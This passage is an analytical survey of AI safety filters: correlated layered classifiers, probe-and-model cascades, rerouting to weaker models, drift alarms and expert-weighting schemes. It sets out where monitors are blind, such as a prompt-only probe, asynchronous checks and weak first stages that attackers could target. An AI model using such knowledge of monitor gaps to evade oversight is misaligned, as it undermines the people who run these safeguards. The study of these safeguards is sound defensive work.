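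The refusals of harmless prompts are better evidence of interaction because they involved no attack. Tested one at a time, the seven layers refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them. Independent refusals would have brought the total to 81, so the layers were largely refusing the same prompts. Such overlap reduces the total number of false alarms, as the $-a_{12}$ term in the formula for false alarms shows. But the assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. Two of the layers change what the language model reads, while the combination rules above assume that no layer alters another's input or output.

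### Written rules and language-model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested five layers of filters for AI agents, which take actions such as running commands on a computer. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in the text of a proposed action. The other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges. Each layer classified the same 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 deserved blocking. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, so the results don't show how the layers would perform against a determined attacker.

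The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that deserved blocking, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a second judge to the first helped less than adding the rules, even though the second judge also missed only 10.5%. Both judges missed 5.2% of the actions, almost five times the 1.1% expected under independence. Of the first judge's 59 misses, the rules caught 52 and the second judge caught 30.

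These figures count an action as caught if a layer referred it to a human reviewer. If referrals count as misses, as they should for a company without reviewers, the median $\phi$ is 0.014 for the four pairs that combine the rules with a judge, and 0.430 for the six pairs of judges. Using judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation. A judge from DeepSeek, tested on 431 of the cases, had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with the other four, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

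Yang converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers. For two layers, this is

$$n = \frac{\ln m_{12}}{\ln \sqrt{m_1m_2}}.$$

$n$ equals 2 if the two layers are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same items. In the worked example with a shared hard tenth, $n = 1.17$. With referrals counted as misses, $n$ was 1.2 to 1.4 for two judges and 1.9 to 2.1 for the rules plus a judge.

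As in the August study, difficulty explains part of the overlap between judges' errors. Yang measured each case's difficulty by counting how many layers outside the pair being compared got it wrong. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the joint misses beyond what independence would predict, depending on which layers were included and how referrals were counted. That range is too wide to be of much use, and Yang warns against treating the remainder as proof that judges share a way of thinking.

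The study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but this does not establish that they are independent. Yang had specified two tests in advance to show independence, and neither did. On another research team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

A layer with independent errors can still miss a lot. The rules missed 53% of 87 cases about cloud services and related systems, which they were not written to cover. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their errors are entirely independent.

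Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud systems. With referrals counted as misses, this cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Yet when Yang added the improved rules to each possible set of three judges, the stack caught the same cases as with the old rules, because the judges had already caught every new catch that could have changed the result. To judge a new layer, a company should therefore test it on the harmful messages that its present filters let through, and compare the whole stack's false alarms before and after adding it.

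## Filter cascades at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which hackers shut down a hospital's computers, and wants the code on the screen to look real. A large language model could probably judge this request quite well, but running one as a filter on every message would be expensive. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a cascade that runs the expensive model on only part of the traffic. The main reason is cost, although in some tests a cascade also made fewer errors than the expensive model alone.

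### Google's probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe reads the activations at a middle layer of the Gemini model that is about to answer the novelist. The probe takes a weighted average of its scores over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a long prompt doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. It adds very little computation because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. It reads only the prompt, so it can't catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request.

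This cascade has two thresholds, so the probe classifies the clear cases and a separate run of Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a yes or no on the rest. The novelist's request could easily go to Gemini, since it combines attack vocabulary with fictional characters.

At the setting with the lowest test error, the probe deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, and the cascade's error was lower than Flash's own 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The saving is large on any of the reported figures, but they aren't quite consistent. If every prompt cost the same, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and deferring about 3%, the share given in an appendix, would cost about a thirty-third.

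The probe alone had an error of 2.64%. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would have reduced that only to about 2.6%, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. In a hypothetical example, the probe is unsure about 8% of prompts and gets 30% of those wrong, but only 1% of the rest. Flash gets 10% of the unsure cases wrong and 2% of the rest. The probe alone has an error of 3.3% and Flash alone has 2.6%, but a cascade that defers only the unsure cases has 1.7%. Deferring more would raise the error again, because Flash would take over prompts that the probe classifies better. Kramár and colleagues found this pattern.

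Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had seen a similar effect at Anthropic. Their two-stage filters cut costs by more than a factor of ten and sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. They think the filters did better because the two stages made different errors, so a lenient first stage removed many of the second stage's false alarms and few of its correct flags. They warn that this advantage may disappear if attackers learn to get past the weaker first stage.

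The evidence that Google's cascade is more accurate than Flash is fairly weak. Most settings have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best amount of deferral using the test data, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger.

The probe's own threshold was set using only short requests for help with cyberattacks and ordinary short prompts that didn't involve coding. The test sets were deliberately different, with coding prompts, long prompts and whole conversations. That makes the test more realistic, but a company with a different mix of traffic would still have to repeat it.

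### The 50 : 5 : 2 weighting

All of these error figures depend on how Kramár and colleagues weighted three kinds of mistake. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses have a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions have a weight of 2. The published totals match the formula

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{50\,a_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,m + 2\,a_{\text{security}}}{57},$$

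where each rate is an average over the test sets of that kind. Flash flagged 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 16.9% of harmless security questions, and missed 11.5% of harmful requests, which gives 2.04%.

The reasoning behind the weights is that attacks are very rare, so the filter should almost never flag ordinary users, while an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. The weights therefore reflect a judgement about how common attacks are in Google's traffic as well as how bad each kind of mistake is. They imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one message in 1,000 is harmful, but slightly less bad than a false alarm if one in ten is, which hardly anyone would accept for cyberattacks.

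Whether the weights of 50 and 2 are appropriate also depends on who the users are. If false alarms are equally bad for everyone, these weights suit a deployment where about one harmless message in 26 is a security question. At a security company, most harmless messages might be security questions. Swapping the two weights while keeping the published error rates moves Flash from first to twelfth among the 16 classifiers. The security test sets are small, so the exact rank means little, but a filter that flags a sixth of its users' legitimate questions would be a poor choice for that company.

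Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, but they changed the weights because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. The probe they later used in the cascade missed 70% of the new jailbreaks before the change and 42% after it. Flash, which has no adjustable threshold in these tests, ranks eighth under the old weights and first under the new ones.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

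Suppose the novelist's villain now makes a nerve agent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from all the model's layers and keeps reading while Claude writes its reply, so it can take into account both what the novelist asked for and how much real chemistry is in the scene.

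Unlike Google's probe, this one can't block anything by itself. If its score is high enough, it escalates the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the raw scores of both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the probe's raw score is 2, equivalent to an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier's is −3, equivalent to about 5%. The combined score is −0.25, or about 44%. In Google's design, the second model's output would replace the probe's score.

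Combining the scores makes sense if the two stages tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a Haiku-based classifier than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks together than either did alone. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges, which gives the pairs a small advantage, but equal weights worked nearly as well for this pair.

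Anthropic ran the full system as a shadow deployment on production traffic for Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, so it scored real messages without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the earlier system. This comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the older figure represents only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and came from a different period. The paper also gives production figures for its own version of the earlier system and for two intermediate designs.

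| System | Compute (earlier system = 100) | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, own version | 100 | 0.073% |
| One full classifier for everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By this comparison, the final system flags about a third less traffic than the earlier system and about a third more than the single full classifier. Some of the flags may be correct, so these aren't exactly false alarm rates. But the final system's false alarm rate on this traffic is very low, at most about 0.05%.

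The final system needs about a fortieth of the compute of the single full classifier. About a threefold saving came from a newer, better optimised classifier, which Anthropic could have used without a cascade, and the cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. The probe matters because the cascade without one spent about 77% of its compute on the first stage, which had to read everything. The paper estimates that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

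Cheaper filtering doesn't seem to have weakened the safeguards, but the evidence can't establish that it strengthened them. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the cascade without a probe. If both systems were equally secure, testers would find at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts almost half the time.

### Calibration on WildChat

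To compare classifiers fairly during development, Anthropic's researchers set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The exception was the first stage of the cascade that had no probe, where they set the threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks.

Two filters with equal refusal rates on WildChat can have different rates elsewhere. The researchers calibrated both the earlier system and the single full classifier to 0.1% on WildChat, but on Claude's production traffic the earlier system flagged 0.073% and the single classifier flagged 0.038%. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, even with all of them set to 0.1% on WildChat. A chemistry department could therefore have good reason to prefer a classifier that performs no better than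 the probe on general conversations.

The production results are good evidence that Anthropic can filter Sonnet 4.5's traffic for these weapons using little compute and with few false alarms. They don't show that this is the best filter for every group of users, since the overall flag rate could stay near 0.05% even if the system flagged a small group, such as chemists, 20 times as often as everyone else.

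### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI had a similar arrangement in 2025. Its internal model, Safety Reasoner, reads content together with a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of this approach, explains that reasoning about every item on a platform would take too much time and compute. Smaller, faster classifiers therefore choose what Safety Reasoner assesses.

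The small classifiers might flag the novelist's hospital scene because it mentions hacking. Safety Reasoner would then check the scene against OpenAI's policy, which could distinguish fictional code from a working attack. OpenAI's report includes no thresholds, escalation rate or error rates for the combined system, so readers can't tell how many harmful messages the small classifiers miss.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of its first stage for biology, a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology at all. Both a pupil's question about cell division and a request for help with a dangerous virus would go to the second stage. Selecting by topic sends more harmless messages to the second model, which uses more compute, but the first classifier's task is easier because it doesn't have to detect bad intentions. Anthropic's first stage looks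 for harmful exchanges, so it escalates fewer messages but has a harder classification task.

Safety Reasoner sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait for its decision. OpenAI can still step in if Safety Reasoner flags something unsafe, but by then the user may have read part of the reply. That delay probably matters less for an insult than for instructions that are dangerous as soon as someone has them.

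On some kinds of content, the second stage, Safety Reasoner, is not much better than a model that needs less compute. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, Safety Reasoner had an F1 score of 82.8, while both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9. On ToxicChat, Safety Reasoner scored 81.3 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 79.9. Safety Reasoner's lead was larger when a model had to apply several policies at once, so how much the second stage helps depends on how complicated the rules are.

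### Rerouting to a weaker model

A filter can reroute a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also released the same underlying model to a few vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cybersecurity cascade much like the one for Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe screens all traffic and a trained language model decides together with the probe. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user. Developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal by default but could choose rerouting instead.

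Rerouting flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them lowers the best threshold for flagging, because false alarms do less harm. If a miss is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, the best threshold for a filter that refuses is about a 1% chance of harm. With rerouting, it falls to about 0.1% if a slightly worse answer is only a tenth as bad as a refusal. However, Opus 4.8 still answers the harmful requests that the filter catches, subject to its own safeguards, so rerouting prevents only the additional harm that Fable 5 could do. This somewhat weakens the case for such a low threshold.

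Anthropic flagged much more than before. It reported in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and covered most requests about biology and chemistry. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many messages and the rules were far broader. Anthropic openly put coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner.

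Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks later, describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic had just retrained its cybersecurity classifier after a report of a way around it, and acknowledged that the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The update therefore made the filter worse for programmers with no interest in security.

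An August update loosened Anthropic's biology filter and reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had rewritten the rules to allow more harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and then retrained the classifier on the new rules. Part of the reduction therefore came from the change in policy rather than from better detection. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

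Rerouting also measurably reduces performance for people who have done nothing suspicious. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although the two are the same model. According to a footnote in Anthropic's results, the cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

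Users can at least see when this happens, which wasn't true of every safeguard at launch. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the original system card about requests to help develop frontier language models. Anthropic had made Claude less effective on these requests without rerouting them. Two days after launch, it replaced that measure with a visible switch to an Opus model.

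The current version, Fable 5.2, still sends many flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for access to Mythos. How a message is handled then depends on who sends it, as with OpenAI's vetted defenders.

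## Adjusting filters when the traffic changes

A company that set its filter's threshold in January may find in March that the share of messages flagged has risen from 1.09% to 1.94%. The company should probably lower the threshold if attackers have discovered the chatbot, but probably not if a lot of novelists have signed up. Correct labels would settle the question, but moderators need time to produce them, so the company has to decide what it can conclude from the filter's own output.

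### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Let $r$ be the catch rate (one minus the miss rate), $a$ the false alarm rate and $\pi$ the base rate. The share of all messages that the filter flags is then

$$f = \pi r + (1-\pi)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{f-a}{r-a}.$$

With a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, a flag rate of 1.94% implies a base rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% that January's flag rate implied. The company can put the new base rate into the threshold formula or use it to pick a setting on the ROC convex hull.

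This works only if both rates stay the same in the new traffic, as they do when only the base rate changes. Suppose nobody sends anything harmful, novelists send 5% of the messages, and the filter flags 20% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. The flag rate is then 1.95%, and the formula again gives a base rate of about 1%, although the true rate is zero. A company that lowered its threshold in response would block even more novelists.

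When harm is rare, mistakes about the false alarm rate matter far more than mistakes about the catch rate. If the base rate is 1% and the catch rate has slipped to 80%, the formula still gives 0.84%. But if the base rate is 0.1% and the false alarm rate has doubled to 2%, the formula gives about 1.2%, which is twelve times too high. If the traffic hasn't changed, a test on 10,000 harmless messages still measures a 1% false alarm rate only to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a base rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

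A stricter threshold makes the estimated base rate less sensitive to changes in the false alarm rate. If a setting catches 70% of harm and flags 0.01% of harmless messages, doubling its false alarm rate would raise the estimate by only about 0.014 percentage points. The company can also repeat the calculation at several thresholds. If only the base rate has changed, the estimates should roughly match, so a large difference suggests that the texts themselves have changed.

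### Alarms on the distribution of scores

A shift alarm compares the filter's recent scores with a reference sample from earlier traffic. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong tested one that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_s \, |F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s)|,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. If 5% of the reference scores are above 0.3, but 40% of the last 100 scores are, then $D$ is at least 0.35. To decide how large $D$ must be for an alarm, Leong ran the calculation on 50 streams of unchanged traffic and chose a value that few of them ever exceeded.

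Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The alarm worked properly in 86.8% of the tests. With a window of 100 messages, it took about 40 messages on average to go off. It never missed a shift entirely, but in the other 106 tests it went off before the change or also went off on a matching stream with no change.

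Real shifts are usually less abrupt. In a simulation that mixed new messages into the old traffic, the alarm caught the change 80% of the time only once the new messages made up 20% of the total. A group of schoolchildren who send 2% of the messages could easily go unnoticed. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 messages. However, two runs of that method on varied harmless traffic gave false alarm rates of about 7% and 100%, and Leong could not reconcile them.

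Varied traffic also caused more false alarms from the main alarm. With one classifier, the share of unchanged streams that set it off rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from a mixture of sources that included code and creative writing. Creative writing was the main cause. The classifier scored 62% of those prompts as unsafe, and even after Leong removed them, the rest had unusual scores. Resetting the alarm on a representative sample reduced its false alarm rate to 2.6%. A company whose users include novelists therefore needs their messages in the reference sample.

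The alarm also responds to changes in scores, whether or not the classifier is making more mistakes. Leong's reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed sharply. The 86.8% therefore measures how often the alarm detected a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The alarm can't detect concept shift, such as a change of policy, if users keep sending the same texts.

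### Reweighting old examples

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to adapt without new labels. It used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels for each message and aims for 90% of these sets to contain the correct one. The system abstains unless the set has exactly one label. To suit the new traffic, it gives each old labelled example $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

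which it estimates by training a small model to tell old messages from new ones.

Reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers. The small model received between 768 and 4,096 numbers about each message but had only a few hundred messages to learn from, so it could separate old messages from new ones perfectly. It therefore classed every old example as untypical of the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight, which is almost the same as not reweighting. On paraphrased harmful requests, Llama Guard's sets contained the correct label 17.5% of the time without reweighting and 19% with it.

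Compressing each message's representation to 32 numbers helped a lot, raising Llama Guard's figure on a collection of jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%. But the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful. This kind of reweighting isn't meant for that situation, so it is hard to know from these results how well the repaired version would work on ordinary covariate shift.

### Choosing a guard model for each message

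A company with two guard models can send each message to the one more likely to get it right. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to choose between the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. They marked a training example as hard if the small model got it wrong and the large one got it right. The router uses the small model's internal activations to judge each message and, if the message looks hard, sends it to the large model.

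This differs from a cascade like Google's, which sends the second classifier every item on which the first has low confidence, whether or not the second would do better. On WildGuard's test set, perfect routing would give an F1 score of 81.0 while using the large model for only 5% of items. The small model alone scores 67.0 and the large one 70.5.

The actual router scored 73.4 on that test set, which resembles its training data. The table gives F1 scores on four datasets it was not trained on.

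| Test set | Small model | Router | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 34.1 | 48.3 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 67.9 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| XSTest | 85.3 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| HarmBench | 78.5 | 84.3 | 84.6 |

On these sets the router no longer beats the large model, but it usually comes close and takes less than half the time. It does worst on OpenAI's set, where simply deferring whenever the small model is unsure gives a score of 76.3. The results also depend on which models are paired. With Granite Guardian as the larger model, the router beat it on XSTest and HarmBench but not on the other two. Lee and colleagues warn that the router depends heavily on how representative its training data are. A router also can't help if both models misclassify a new kind of message.

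### Predicting when a guard model is wrong

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied a related problem, how to check a filter when privacy rules prevent anyone from reading users' messages. They gave a second model the text and the filter's decision and asked it whether the decision was correct. To simulate a change in traffic, they held out each of 13 public datasets in turn and took all their labelled examples from the other 12.

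Since each decision is a yes or a no, the company can reverse any that the second model predicts is wrong, and the corrected guard is then as accurate as the second model's predictions. The best predictor, GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, raised average accuracy from 58% to 84% for a small Granite Guardian model, from 68% to 79% for Qwen3Guard and from 69% to 83% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The gains varied a lot between datasets, and the version that helped Qwen3Guard most improved on it for only six of the 13. Some of the gain probably comes from GPT-5.4 recognising harmful text better than these guards do. If so, a company that can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every message might do as well using it as the filter.

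Smaller predictors, which also give a probability that each decision is right, ranked decisions well but estimated accuracy poorly. Even in the best case, their probabilities differed from the true accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so a company can't average them to measure its filter's accuracy. It can use the ranking to choose which messages to check again. Faulkner and colleagues could keep the 24% to 36% of decisions that the best predictors ranked highest, depending on the guard, with an error rate of at most 10%. But they needed correct labels to find the cut-off, and a company facing new traffic doesn't have them.

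A small labelled sample of the new traffic would help. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a similar "audit" model on such a sample. They point out that some shifts hurt a classifier much more than others, so predicting its failures is more useful than detecting a shift.

### Weighting filters by past success

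If the company keeps receiving correct labels, it can keep learning which filter to trust. The theory of prediction with expert advice covers this case. There are $N$ filters and $T$ messages. For each message, the company sees every filter's decision, makes its own and then learns the correct label. It gives filter $i$ the weight $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the number of errors the filter has made so far and $\eta$ controls how quickly errors reduce the weight.

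*SafePredict* (2017) describes a version that picks one filter at random for each message, with probability proportional to its weight. With $\eta = 0.041$, a filter with 50 errors is nearly eight times as likely to be picked as one with 100.

The guarantee compares the scheme's expected errors, $\hat L$, with those of the best single filter, $L^*$. The proof tracks the sum of the weights. The sum starts at $N$ and can't fall below the best filter's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. By a standard inequality, whenever the scheme has an expected error of $\ell$ on a message, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least $\eta\ell - \eta^2/8$. Adding this up over all the messages gives

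$$\hat L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ makes the right side $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. For eight filters and 10,000 labelled decisions, this is about 102 errors, so if the best filter makes 300, the scheme should make at most about 402. Choosing this $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, about 144 errors in this example, for a scheme that lowers $\eta$ over time and doesn't require $T$ in advance.

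The bound holds wherever the messages come from, even if attackers choose them, as long as the attackers can't predict which filter the scheme will pick. But it compares the scheme only with the best *fixed* filter, which may be a poor standard when the traffic changes. Suppose one filter has an error rate of 1% on the first 5,000 messages and 20% on the next 5,000, a second has the reverse, and the rest are worse. Each of the two makes 1,050 errors. The scheme comes to favor the first filter and keeps favoring it for almost the whole second half, so it also makes about 1,050 errors. Switching filters after the first 5,000 messages would give only 100. Discounting old errors would help the scheme adapt faster.

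The bound is also weak when harm is rare. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that passes everything makes about one error in 10,000 messages, so a bound that allows 102 more errors is useless. If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the allowance grows to the equivalent of 10,200 false alarms.

Missing labels are probably the main obstacle in practice. When labels arrive weeks late, the weights reflect traffic from weeks ago. If moderators review only the messages that the company blocked, nobody records the harm that got through, and a filter that would have caught it gets no credit. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) mentions well-studied variants in which the forecaster has only limited information about the losses. One remedy is to label a random sample. With labels for a random 1% of a million messages, the guarantee limits the excess to about 10,200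 errors, or one percentage point, compared with about 1,020, or a tenth of a point, if all of them were labeled.

### Schurz and Wolpert on the no-free-lunch theorem

The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of labels, which seems to contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) uses results of this kind to answer Hume's problem of induction. He first argues from the mathematics that weighting methods by their past success, which he calls meta-induction, is the optimal way to use whatever methods are available. He then observes that methods that learn from experience have been more successful so far, so meta-induction favours them. Sterkenburg has challenged this argument.

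Wolpert (2021) replies in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the theorem also applies to these schemes. Any way of weighting the filters is wrong about the next message half the time, averaged over all labellings. He accepts the guarantee but describes it as a "head-to-head" comparison between algorithms, which the theorem permits.

An example with two messages shows how both results can be true. One filter flags everything and another passes everything. The scheme chooses a filter by coin toss for the first message, then uses the filter that was right about the first message to classify the second. The table gives the expected number of errors.

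| Correct labels | Flag everything | Pass everything | Scheme | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, harmful | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmful, harmless | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Harmless, harmful | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Harmless, harmless | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The theorem is about the bottom row, where both filters and the scheme have the same average. The guarantee is about the gap between the last two columns in each row, where the scheme is never more than half an error behind the better filter. Each filter alone can be two errors behind. In exchange, the scheme does slightly worse than both filters when the labels are mixed.

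The same thing happens with eight filters and 10,000 messages. Under the uniform average, the expected number of errors is 5,000 for each filter and for the scheme. If each pair of filters disagrees on half the messages, the best of the eight will typically make about 4,930 errors by chance. The scheme therefore makes about 70 more errors than the best filter, well within the limit of 102. As with cross-validation, the guarantee holds but is almost useless under this average.

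Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, makes the corresponding point about infinite sequences. The uniform average assigns zero total probability to the sequences on which meta-induction does better than its inferior rivals, so its successes there can't affect the average. He argues that we shouldn't rule those sequences out in advance, since they are the only ones on which any intelligent method has a chance of succeeding. He accepts a small short-run loss in exchange for doing well in regular environments and avoiding disaster in irregular ones.

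Wolpert and Schurz still disagree about whether the guarantee is a reason to use the scheme. Wolpert holds that under conventional Bayesian decision theory, head-to-head comparisons give no reason to prefer one algorithm to another, and that any such method fails in some circumstances where its opposite succeeds. Schurz answers that the opposite method can be added to the list too, and meta-induction will then learn to follow it. A company could add the rule that reverses the nearest label, which worked better for novelists than the rule that copies it.

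Wolpert seems right that the guarantee can't show that any filter on the list is good. But a company that has rejected the uniform average, and has reason to think at least one of its filters works, can use the guarantee without knowing which one, as long as it updates its weights as the labels come in. Wolpert notes that scientists don't revise their theories after every observation, and a company that reconsiders its filters once a year isn't following the scheme either.
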